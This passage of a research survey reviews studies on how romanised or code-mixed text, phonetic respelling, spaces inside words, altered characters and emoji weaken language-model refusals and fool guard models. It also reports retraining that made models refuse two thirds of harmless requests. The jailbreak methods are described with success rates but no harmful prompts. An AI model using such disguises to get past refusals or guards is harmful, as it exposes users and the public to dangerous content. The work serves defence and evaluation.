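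The team measured activations only for standard translation, so only the first of these explanations has direct support. The other two are guesses based on the pattern of refusals. Even for standard translation, the team did not test whether changing the activations restores refusal, and they list that experiment as future work.

### Romanised text in South Asian languages

Romanised text still reduces safety under a more careful scoring method. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,351 offensive or harmful prompts in Bangla (Bengali). Each prompt had three versions, one in Bangla script, one that mixed in English, Hindi or Urdu words, and one in Latin letters. Bangla speakers use all three forms online, but software produced the mixed and romanised versions in this test.

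The researchers counted a reply as appropriate if it usefully answered a merely offensive prompt, or if it refused or safely redirected a harmful request. The average rate of appropriate replies was 78.3% in Bangla script, 77.0% in mixed text and 68.0% in romanised text.

Models failed for different reasons. GPT-4.1 mini handled offensive prompts about equally well in Bangla script (84.7% appropriate) and Latin letters (83.8%), so it evidently understood the romanised text. But on the most serious requests, romanisation lowered its rate of appropriate responses from 68.3% to 51.9%. For Cohere's Command A+, the rate on offensive prompts fell from 71.0% to 25.2%, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to a failure to understand the text.

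But in IndicJR, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that romanisation lowered the jailbreak rate from 75.5% to 41.6%, averaged over 12 models and 12 languages. This doesn't show that models refuse harmful requests more often when they're written in Latin letters, because the tasks in this part of the test were harmless. Replies also had to follow a set format, and those that broke it counted as abstentions, so a model that struggled with romanised text could look safer.

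### Words spelled by ear

In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested whether phonetic spelling weakens refusal further. They rewrote 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios in English, turned these into a romanised mixture of Hindi and English, and then respelled the most sensitive words phonetically. The English baseline therefore already used a hypothetical framing, which can itself weaken refusal.

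They also checked whether replies addressed the original request:

relevance rate = relevant replies ÷ (relevant replies + irrelevant replies)

Refusals don't count in either part of the fraction. GPT-4o mini judged both success and relevance.

| Model | Success, English | Success, mixed | Success, mixed and respelled | Relevance, mixed and respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 98.8% |
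| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 74.5% |

For GPT-4o mini and Llama, mixing languages and respelling words phonetically each made attacks more successful, and almost all the replies that weren't refusals stayed on topic. These models understood the requests and still answered them, so confusion is a poor explanation for their results. Respelling did not make attacks on Gemma or Mistral more successful, and these models often drifted off topic, so confusion could plausibly explain part of their results.

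GPT-4o mini's relevance rate was only 56% on CSRT-style mixtures that the team made from the same scenarios. The mixture of Hindi and English, which is much closer to how people write, was far easier for the model to follow.

Aswal and Jaiswal trace the failure to the tokenizer, which breaks respelled words into pieces unrelated to their meaning. They estimated how much each token in a request pushed Llama towards a safe reply. Sensitive words in standard spelling had a strong influence, but the pieces of respelled words had little.

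They made these estimates only for requests where respelling had worked especially well. In the example they print, the respelled version also replaces one sensitive English word with its Hindi equivalent, so spelling isn't the only difference. The study has no version with respelled English alone, and it covers no language besides Hindi.

Another of their experiments suggests that the tokenizer is only part of the problem. They trained a classifier on Llama's activations to tell the harmful English scenarios from ordinary requests, then tested it on respelled text. Its accuracy was no better than chance in the earliest layers, about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and back to chance from layer 24. The ordinary requests did not closely resemble the harmful scenarios, so the classifier may have detected only the topic. Still, Llama's middle layers seem to have recovered the meaning of the respelled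 words.

The team then retrained only the layers after 17, to bring Llama's output for respelled requests closer to its output for the English versions. On 521 new requests that software had mixed and respelled, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 22%, and the relevance rate changed little, from 94% to 91%. Unfamiliar tokens may trigger the failure, but the team did not change the tokenizer, so a model can learn to refuse more of these requests without a new one.

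## How spaces, altered characters and emoji disrupt refusal

A small edit, such as one added space or emoji, can weaken a model's refusal even when the request is in English and easy for a person to read. The edit changes the tokens the model receives, which makes the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. It may then comply, or it may still refuse a few words later. Researchers have traced these steps in small open models. There have been fewer tests of stronger models, but those tests suggest that simple disguises now rarely work on them.

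### What one edit does to the tokens

Most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging, so a space inside a word prevents any merge across it. The table applies the invented merges from the earlier "umbrella" example to four edited versions of the word. It leaves out the space, which many tokenizers attach to the next word, and assumes that the tokenizer has learned no merges for the emoji.

| Text | Tokens | Number |
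|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella | 1 |
| umb rella | um · b · r · ella | 4 |
| umbre11a | um · br · e · 1 · 1 · a | 6 |
| umb🌂rella | um · b · (four for the emoji) · r · ella | 8 |
| umbrella 🌂 | umbrella · (four for the emoji) | 5 |

The first three edits destroy the token for "umbrella". The last one leaves it whole and adds new tokens beside it.

Models can often work out a word from unusual pieces. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" would spell the same word. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) gave three small models quiz questions split in unusual ways, and accuracy fell only gradually as the splits moved further from the normal ones. They also found that tokenizing a harmful request differently, without changing its text, can weaken refusal.

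### The logit gap

Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, use these scores to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing:

logit gap = highest logit of a refusal token − highest logit of a compliance token

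Their refusal tokens include "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I", and their compliance tokens include "Sure", "Okay" and "Here". With invented numbers, the calculation for one harmful request might look like this:

| Possible first token | Logit, original request | Logit, same request with split words |
|---|---|---|
| I | 18 | 11 |
| Sorry | 16 | 10 |
| Here | 9 | 13 |
| Sure | 7 | 9 |
| Logit gap | 18 − 9 = +9 | 11 − 13 = −2 |

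Each additional point in the gap multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. At +9, the best refusal token is about 8,100 times as likely as the best compliance token. At −2, the compliance token is about 7 times as likely as the refusal token, so the answer will probably begin with "Here".

The gap describes only the first token. An answer that begins with "I" can continue "I can help", and one that begins with "Here" can turn into a warning. Li and colleagues compared the gap with how four models actually responded to 100 harmful requests each. The gap separated refusals from other answers well in Llama 3.1 8B (AUC 0.98) but poorly in Qwen2.5 7B (AUC 0.66).

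### Splitting words in five models

The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, added spaces inside words in 50 HarmBench requests. They chose the positions to lower the gap, so the results apply to determined attempts, not ordinary typing mistakes.

| Model | Requests with a positive gap | Gap turned negative | Harmful answers after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
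| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | not reported |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |

In every model family, adding spaces reversed the gap for at least 80% of the requests whose gap was initially positive. Placing spaces at random in requests to Qwen3 reversed it for 29% of them.

Across four models, 80 of the 167 answers that followed a reversal (48%) were harmful. Li and colleagues call all 80 genuinely harmful, but only 30 (18% of the 167) fully met the request. The other 50 met it partly and with significant caveats. The remaining 52% refused after all, stayed general or answered a different question, so some reflect a late recovery and others probably reflect confusion. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the first 300 characters of each answer and would have missed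 any later change.

The models might have given some of the harmful answers even without the spaces. Mistral had a positive gap on all 50 requests, but in the separate comparison it complied with 48 of 100 unaltered ones. The study doesn't report how many of the 167 requests the models would have answered anyway, so the 48% probably overstates the effect of splitting words, especially for Mistral. Llama complied with only 12 of 100 unaltered requests, so its 56% is much stronger evidence of that effect.

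The rates were far lower in another of the team's tests. They edited 200 requests to Qwen3 in seven ways, including adding spaces, changing capitalization and replacing letters with digits. Each kind of edit led to fully harmful answers to between one and six requests.

### Which edits matter

Any edit that changes the tokens could disturb a model, so the team checked whether splitting words has an effect of its own. They added eight types of unusual Unicode character that left the important words whole. These characters moved the gap by 0.48 points on average, while spaces inside words moved it by 1.07, about 2.2 times as much. The team ran this check only on Qwen3, so it needs to be repeated on the other model families.

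They also replaced single letters in the requests, one at a time, making about 520,000 changes across four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% of the replacements, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than one point. The sensitive positions were mostly in words that Gemini had separately labelled as related to safety. To disrupt refusal, an edit usually has to damage a word that marks the request as dangerous, since changing the tokens alone is evidently not enough.

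A further experiment supports this. The researchers altered one word in each request, either a safety-related word or a neutral one, in up to 200 random ways. They then counted how many requests had at least one version that avoided refusal.

| Requests with at least one non-refusal | Safety-related word altered | Neutral word altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.0% | 25.0% |
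| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3% | 58.1% |

The experiment counted refusals with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Damaging the most important word also makes a request harder to understand, and the program counts a confused reply as a non-refusal. When Gemini judged whether the answers were harmful, altering safety-related words led to more harmful answers in only four of the six models. The experiment is good evidence that these words trigger refusal, but weaker evidence that a model gives real help once they are damaged.

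Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a request gets through, as they do with translation into several languages. Llama failed to refuse 5.0% of requests after one random change to a safety-related word and 40.9% when the team could try 200 such changes. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found the same pattern in two GPT-4 series models. Over more than 3,200 runs with small rewordings, both models refused over 94% of the time, but about a third of the requests they had refused at first got through in at least one version.

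### Where the signal weakens inside the model

Li and colleagues estimated how much each layer raises or lowers the logit gap. In all five models, most layers lowered it, but a few in the last 30% of the network raised it by more than the others lowered it. In Qwen3, 4 of 36 layers produced most of the increase, and the last layer alone added 53 points. The estimates account for 65% to 87% of the gap, because layers also affect one another in ways that adding up their separate effects doesn't capture.

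The team used activation patching to find where in the model split words disrupt refusal. They ran an altered request through the model and replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from the original request. If this restores most of the gap, the information lost by that layer was important for refusal.

The paper places the disruption in the last 30% of layers, but the patching results fit this only in Gemma, where the most effective layer to patch was at the very end. It was layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3, 14 of 32 in Llama and 9 of 32 in Mistral. A more natural reading is that the late layers produce the refusal from information that earlier layers supply, and split words damage that information before it reaches them. With 20 requests per model and margins of error of 16 to 21 points, the exact layers are uncertain.

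The later layers may still be a good place to repair refusal. Aswal and Jaiswal roughly halved the success rate of phonetically respelled requests by retraining only the later layers of Llama.

### Missing examples as the cause

The team attributes this to a form of mismatched generalisation, in which pretraining text contains many typos and odd spacing but the safety examples contain none.

Results from three of the models directly support part of this account. Before safety training, their average gap on harmful requests was only 1.6 to 2.6 points, compared with 9.0 to 15.7 in the finished versions. Most of the signal that split words disrupt therefore comes from training after pretraining.

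Li and colleagues also searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no request that someone had deliberately split or disguised. When they tested the search program on requests they had altered themselves, it caught every one with at least ten added spaces but only 30% of those with three, so it could have missed a few lightly altered requests. The companies behind the five models haven't published their own safety data, so the public datasets are only a stand-in for it.

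The claim that models read split words easily is less well supported. When asked to identify 20 safety-related words from their split pieces, the models got between 30% and 60% right.

### What happened when the team added the missing examples

If the only problem were that the training data lacked altered text, adding some should teach a model to refuse altered harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested this with 55 retrained versions of the five models. In the versions shown below, half of the harmful training requests contained added spaces, swapped characters or similar edits.

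The study compared supervised training, which gives the model refusals to imitate, with preference training by direct preference optimization (DPO). The attack success rate is the share of 200 requests for which at least one of up to 200 altered versions got an at least partly harmful answer. The harmless requests are the 250 in XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Attack success: before | after preference training | after supervised training | Harmless requests refused: before | after preference training | after supervised training |
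|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |

Preference training didn't reliably protect the models, though it also didn't make them refuse more harmless requests. Only Mistral showed a promising result. When the team repeated its training four times on a smaller set of examples, changing only the random starting conditions, the attack success rate ranged from 20% to 37%. The improvement is of little use to a developer because it depends so much on chance.

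According to the paper, supervised training worked in three of the five families (Llama, Mistral and Gemma), but only by making the models refuse far more in general. Llama and Gemma became hard to attack but also refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Mistral hardly belongs in this group, because its attack success rate fell by less than five points. Its large change was in the share of positive logit gaps that added spaces could reverse, which fell from 94% to 22% for harmful requests and from 95.5% to 4% for harmless ones.

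That second measure helps to distinguish a real repair from a blanket increase in refusal. If a model has learned to recognise danger in split words, its refusals of harmful requests should become harder to reverse, while its mistaken refusals of harmless ones should stay about as easy to reverse as before. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, both kinds of refusal became much harder to reverse.

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing examples are a necessary but not sufficient cause. The experiment supports "not sufficient" better than "necessary", because in Llama, supervised training on unaltered requests also made refusals of both kinds much harder to reverse. The extra refusals in the training data could therefore explain the change, with or without the altered spelling.

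The experiment doesn't rule out fixing the problem with training data. Most of the training sets had 1,000 examples or fewer, and the team trained only a small add-on to each model, leaving the original parameters unchanged. Developers with far more data can also include altered harmless requests, so that models don't learn to refuse a request just because its spelling is odd. The small differences in the table deserve little weight, since the attack success rate for the same version varied by up to 18 points depending on which model judged the answers.

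### What emoji add

An emoji inside a word splits it, as a space does. An emoji can also replace a word, as in "Where can I buy a 🌂?" Emoji can change the tone too. "🎮 Find me an umbrella 😊" reads more like a game than the same sentence without emoji.

These effects need different tests, and the evidence on splitting words is mostly indirect. The results for spaces suggest that an emoji in the middle of a safety-related word would weaken refusal. An emoji placed there can also cause guard models to misclassify text. An emoji beside a word leaves the word's token intact and should have less effect.

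*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five open models on 2,100 prompts to compare emoji with other changes to the text. Its labels separated safe handling from a failure to understand. The models mostly understood prompts with emoji or invisible characters, and whether these changes made harmful answers more common depended on the model. The models mostly failed to understand encoded text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols, and harmful answers fell almost to zero.

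### A small test of emoji requests

In *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Gopinadh and Hussain (2026) sent four open models 50 requests in which emoji replaced the main words.

| Model | Restricted content | Partial or ambiguous | Refused or off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 (10%) | 15 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 (10%) | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 (6%) | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0 (0%) | 25 | 25 |

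The test can't show that emoji weaken refusal, because it has no results for the same requests in plain words. The models gave many partial answers, often interpreting the request as harmless, which suggests that they were frequently guessing at the meaning. A program first sorted the replies by keywords, counting words such as "harm" and "attack" as signs of success, and then a person checked them.

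Gopinadh and Hussain report a clear statistical difference between the models, with a chi-square value of 32.94. But the counts in the table give about 9.4, which chance alone would match or exceed about 15% of the time. Qwen's zero is therefore weak evidence that it resists emoji better than the other models. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, 2026) later presented the same results, so it isn't independent confirmation.

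### Separating the emoji from the rewording

*When 😊 Turns Hostile* (Cui, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that does include a plain-text comparison. The researchers had a language model rewrite the 520 AdvBench requests with emoji, and people then corrected versions that had lost the original meaning. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only answers with a 5 counted.

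They also tested the rewritten requests with every emoji turned back into words, and again with the emoji simply deleted.

| Share of answers with the highest harm score | Original request | Rewritten, emoji turned into words | Rewritten, with emoji | Rewritten, emoji deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 14.0% | 65.8% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 55.2% | 65.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
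| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 30.3% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| Average of all seven models | 1.5% | 25.3% | 50.1% | 18.7% |

On average, about half of the increase came from the rewording and half from the emoji, but the split varied greatly by model. Emoji accounted for most of the increase in GPT-4o and Llama, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered most of the reworded requests even without emoji.

The last column is strange because nearly a fifth of the answers still got the highest harm score, even though deleting the emoji often removes the main nouns from a sentence. Either the remaining words revealed the aim or the judge scored generously. The team also told the models to answer directly and briefly, because they otherwise tended to explain the emoji at length. This instruction may have discouraged refusals, so the comparison between columns is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

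On a smaller set of 50 requests, Cui and colleagues compared the effects of emoji that replaced sensitive words and emoji that set a playful tone. With both present, the average rate was 51%. It fell to 33% when they restored only the words, and to 47% when they removed only the tone-setting emoji. The emoji that replaced words therefore mattered considerably more. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, removing the tone-setting emoji did not change the rate.

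The same 50 requests also worked after machine translation, with an average success rate between 36% and 48% in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, compared with 51% in English. All four are high-resource languages, and the team did not test plain requests in them.

### Why a model answers an emoji request

The models could often identify the harmful meaning when asked directly. Cui and colleagues replaced the sensitive words in 100 requests with emoji and asked four models whether the emoji conveyed harmful intent. GPT-4o answered yes for 87% of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 81%, Qwen2.5 7B for 65% and Llama 3 8B for 41%. For GPT-4o in particular, the problem looks more like failing to act on the harm than failing to detect it. But asking directly about harm is a strong hint, and a model may not detect the harm while answering the request.

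The team also measured the first word of the answer, as Li and colleagues did for spaces:

change in refusal = log-probability of the first refusal token with emoji − log-probability of the same token without emoji

The change was consistently negative in GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which means that emoji made these models less likely to begin with a refusal. Unlike the logit gap, this measure doesn't include compliance tokens, so a negative value can also mean that the model was about to ask what the emoji meant.

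Tokenization probably contributes to emoji's effect on refusal. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 split over 97% of 1,393 common emoji into several tokens, which have almost nothing in common with the tokens of the corresponding words. If a refusal depends on particular words, emoji that replace those words are unlikely to trigger it.

Cui and colleagues suspect that pretraining text also contributes. They collected 398 web passages containing emoji that were common in their requests, and GPT-4o judged that about a third of those emoji appeared in contexts such as gambling, fraud or illegal downloads. This explanation remains a guess because they did not compare the passages with similar ones without emoji, or test a model pretrained without such text.

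Emotional tone can also make a model more likely to refuse. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence of emotional text to requests without changing the task. Llama 3.1 8B then refused or failed to help with 21.4% of harmless requests, up from 17.2%, while its responses to harmful requests showed no consistent shift. The study used words rather than emoji, but the result is a reason to include harmless requests in any test of tone.

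### Reasoning before answering

Models that reason before they answer can repair a split word first. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, a small model, on 200 altered requests and found an attack success rate of 5.5% without reasoning and 1.5% with it, a difference of only eight requests. In the examples they print, the model writes the altered word normally in its reasoning, identifies the request as dangerous and refuses. Without reasoning, it treats the same word as a typo and either answers or asks what the user means.

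Reasoning doesn't protect a model from typos on every task. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on ordinary tasks with keyboard errors in the text. Its accuracy fell by an average of 14.7 points when it reasoned, more than when it did not. The drop was largest on mathematics problems. The two findings are compatible, because one misread number can ruin a calculation, but a model may need to recognise only one dangerous word to refuse.

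### Current frontier models

The best evidence on recent commercial models concerns fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encoding it in Base64, using a simple cipher or splitting it into parts. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six such methods, some of which were role plays or other templates, to 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

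| Model | Harmful answers to fixed disguises | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 of 46,956 | 0.17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 46,956 | 0.04% |

These rates are lower limits, because the judges saw only answers that a first scoring model flagged. An automated attacker that rewrote its requests in response to the model's answers succeeded much more often, in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. These two models are more vulnerable to a plausible new framing than to unusual characters.

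Franco did not test added spaces or emoji as separate categories and did not run the fixed disguises on the newer Fable 5.1. The result for Fable 5 may not apply to Fable 5.1. In tests of both models that used rewording and persuasion, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers in 8.2% of attempts and Fable 5 in 2.7%, although the model attacking Fable 5.1 was also newer.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques for the improvement. The tests cover such attempts in general, so the figure doesn't measure how Astra handles split words or emoji in particular. The high emoji rates in Cui and colleagues' study come from models that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba released between 2023 and early 2025. Running the same requests on current models would show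 how much of that weakness remains.

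## Guard models and text cleaning

A company can also add protection without retraining its main model, by screening messages with a guard model or cleaning up odd characters before the text reaches any model. But guard models work less well in some languages too, including some that their developers list as supported, and cleaning rules that suit English can damage ordinary Persian, Russian or Sinhala text.

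### What a guard model does

A guard model reads a user's request, sometimes together with the main model's answer, and outputs a label. PolyGuard, an open guard model for 17 languages, labels text as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. For answers, it also labels whether the main model refused (*SalamahBench*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, according to *TWGuard* (2026). Whoever runs it decides whether "controversial" counts as harmful (the strict setting) or harmless (the loose setting).

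Guard models are often much smaller than the main model, and their training data covers fewer languages. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier guards. All five are built on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and three were trained only on English examples. A large chatbot may therefore follow a request in Yoruba that its guard can barely interpret.

Researchers usually score guards with a measure called F1, which combines two others:

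precision = share of flagged texts that are harmful

recall = share of harmful texts that the guard flags

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*SingGuard* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in the loose setting, on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in 28 languages. Of the prompts the guard flagged, 97.6% were harmful (precision), but it caught only 35.4% of the harmful prompts (recall), which gives an F1 of 52%. *PGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 88% for the same guard on RTP-LX. Most of the difference probably comes from how the "controversial" label was counted, so a guard's score means little unless the setting is known.

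### Claimed coverage and independent tests

Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, while PolyGuard covers 17. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested both models in eleven of PolyGuard's languages, using sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or open insults.

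| | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 63.9% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

Both guards flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language because they flagged less of everything in it. Reporting only false alarms would therefore make the guards wrongly appear to serve Hindi speakers best.

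A larger guard model helped in most languages but made little or no difference in the two weakest, Arabic and romanised Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues compared the 0.6-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard. The average AUC for separating hateful from harmless sentences in nine languages was 0.65 with the smaller version and 0.81 with the larger. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, close to chance.

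These guards are designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not to detect hate speech. All three researchers also have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour. Still, PolyGuard's results show that a guard can list a language as supported and protect it poorly.

Newer guards score higher, though sometimes on tests that influenced their training. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that reached an F1 of 83.1% on a benchmark of model answers in 17 languages, compared with 78.1% for a Qwen3Guard model five times its size. HaloGuard's developers had used its failures on that benchmark as a starting point for extra training examples.

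### Guards in African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on about 1,000 requests in each of ten African languages, including Hausa, Oromo and Wolof. A language model wrote two harmful and two harmless requests for each local scenario, so a guard could not label a request correctly from its topic alone. Native speakers checked the labels and translations.

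Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53% or less, hardly better than guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the others mostly flagged harmless ones. General-purpose models usually did better than the specialised guards, and a 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages reached an F1 of 90.6%.

Azime and colleagues also trained a guard model with 270 million parameters, which performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. But its training and test requests came from the same process, so it could do worse on messages from real users.

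*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guard models can tell if a chatbot has broken a policy of five to eight rules during a conversation. The conversations were based on questions by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

| | All in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | Both in an African language |
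|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |

Most scores fell sharply outside English. Abdullahi and colleagues call the last column "full localization", but the English conversations were already set in African countries, and Google Translate produced the other versions. The drop therefore comes from the change of language and any translation errors, and doesn't show whether local content is harder for a guard. *TukaBench* (2026) compared requests with African settings to direct translations and found more failures with the African settings, but it tested main models, not guards.

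PolyGuard's scores were steady but low. The researchers made one compliant and one rule-breaking conversation from each question, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67%, and PolyGuard scored below that in all three columns. It also classifies text by its own fixed categories, which may not match the policies in the test.

The largest version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model that applies whatever rules it is given, scored almost 30 points higher when the rules stayed in English than when they were translated. DynaGuard, another guard of this kind, did better with translated rules, so a developer has to test both options.

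### A guard that uses the main model's activations

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) builds a guard from the activations that the main model already computes when it reads a request, so the guard doesn't have to be a separate language model. The method, called OMNIGuard here, works in three steps.

1. **Find a layer that languages share.** The team ran English sentences and their translations through Llama 3.3 70B. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations of a sentence and its translation were, and subtracted the similarity of unrelated sentences.
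2. **Train a small classifier.** They took 2,800 harmful and harmless English requests, translated them, and trained a small neural network on the activations from the best layer. They used only half of their 73 "languages", 20 of which were ciphers and encodings such as Base64.
3. **Screen new requests.** The classifier labels the activations of each new request as harmful or harmless. The main model itself stays unchanged.

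The measure in the first step is:

universality score = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

Suppose that at one layer, translations have an average similarity of 0.80 and unrelated sentences have 0.30. The score is the difference, 0.50, so the layer responds strongly to meaning. At another layer the figures might be 0.90 and 0.85, for a score of 0.05, because almost all sentences look alike there. In Llama, the score for human languages peaked at layer 57, about two thirds of the way through the network. The score for ciphers was much lower.

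OMNIGuard classified 86.4% of texts correctly on average across six multilingual tests, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 11.57% over the strongest competing method, far more than this difference of about three points. OMNIGuard averaged 86.2% across 53 human languages and 73.1% across the 20 ciphers. It was about 120 times as fast as the next fastest method because it reuses activations the language model has already computed.

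A guard that flagged everything would score 100% on some of these tests. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so OMNIGuard's 93.8% is the share it flagged. A Ukrainian test appears to be about half harmless, since a guard that flagged almost nothing in MultiJail scored 50.1% on it. OMNIGuard scored 73.1% on the Ukrainian test and PolyGuard scored 76.1%. The evidence that OMNIGuard detects harm in many languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that it avoids false alarms.

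OMNIGuard uses the main model's own activations, which removes the mismatch between a capable main model and a weaker guard. But it can't detect harm that the main model doesn't represent, and only someone with access to those activations can use it.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate guard model, MrGuard, to explain its reasoning before giving a label. GPT-4o mini translated English examples into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian and wrote explanations for the guard to imitate. The team then rewarded correct labels in three rounds, adding requests with more slang and local references each time. On MultiJail languages absent from its training data, MrGuard's F1 was 96.2%, compared with 78.3% for the best of five earlier guards.

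### Emoji in front of a guard

An emoji inside a word changes the tokens a guard receives, as it does for the main model. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three guards, using six collections of attacks on Llama 3 8B.

| Attacks that the guard let through | Without emoji | With emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 90.5% |
| SelfDefend | 43.7% | 43.1% |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 2.2% |

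SelfGrader, the team's own method, asks a language model to grade how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. It doesn't use the number the model would write. It takes the probability of every possible number and works out the average. A second prompt asks how harmless the request is, and the two grades are combined:

score = ½ × harm grade + ½ × (100 − harmlessness grade)

SelfGrader blocks any request that scores above 50. An invented example shows why averaging can help. Suppose emoji make the model uncertain, so it gives a 40% probability to a harm grade of 30, and 30% each to 60 and 80. The most likely grade is 30, which would let the request through. The average is 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 54. If the harmlessness grade is 40, the final score is ½ × 54 + ½ × (100 − 40) = 57, and SelfGrader blocks the request.

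The average in the table is stable, but individual results changed in both directions. With emoji, SelfGrader let through 9.1% of attacks written by people, up from 1.3%, but none of the MultiJail requests, down from 11.7%. Zhang and colleagues write that emoji also reduced the share of attacks that ended in a harmful answer, but their tables show a small rise, from 0.11% to 0.36%.

Besides its scoring rule, SelfGrader relies on graded examples in its prompt, and without them it let through 70% of ordinary attacks. Without the harmlessness grade, it blocked 29% of harmless requests instead of 2%. The team didn't repeat these comparisons with emoji, so it's unclear which part of the method makes SelfGrader resistant to them. They also didn't add emoji to the harmless requests, so we don't know whether SelfGrader treats emoji themselves as suspicious.

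### Cleaning the text first

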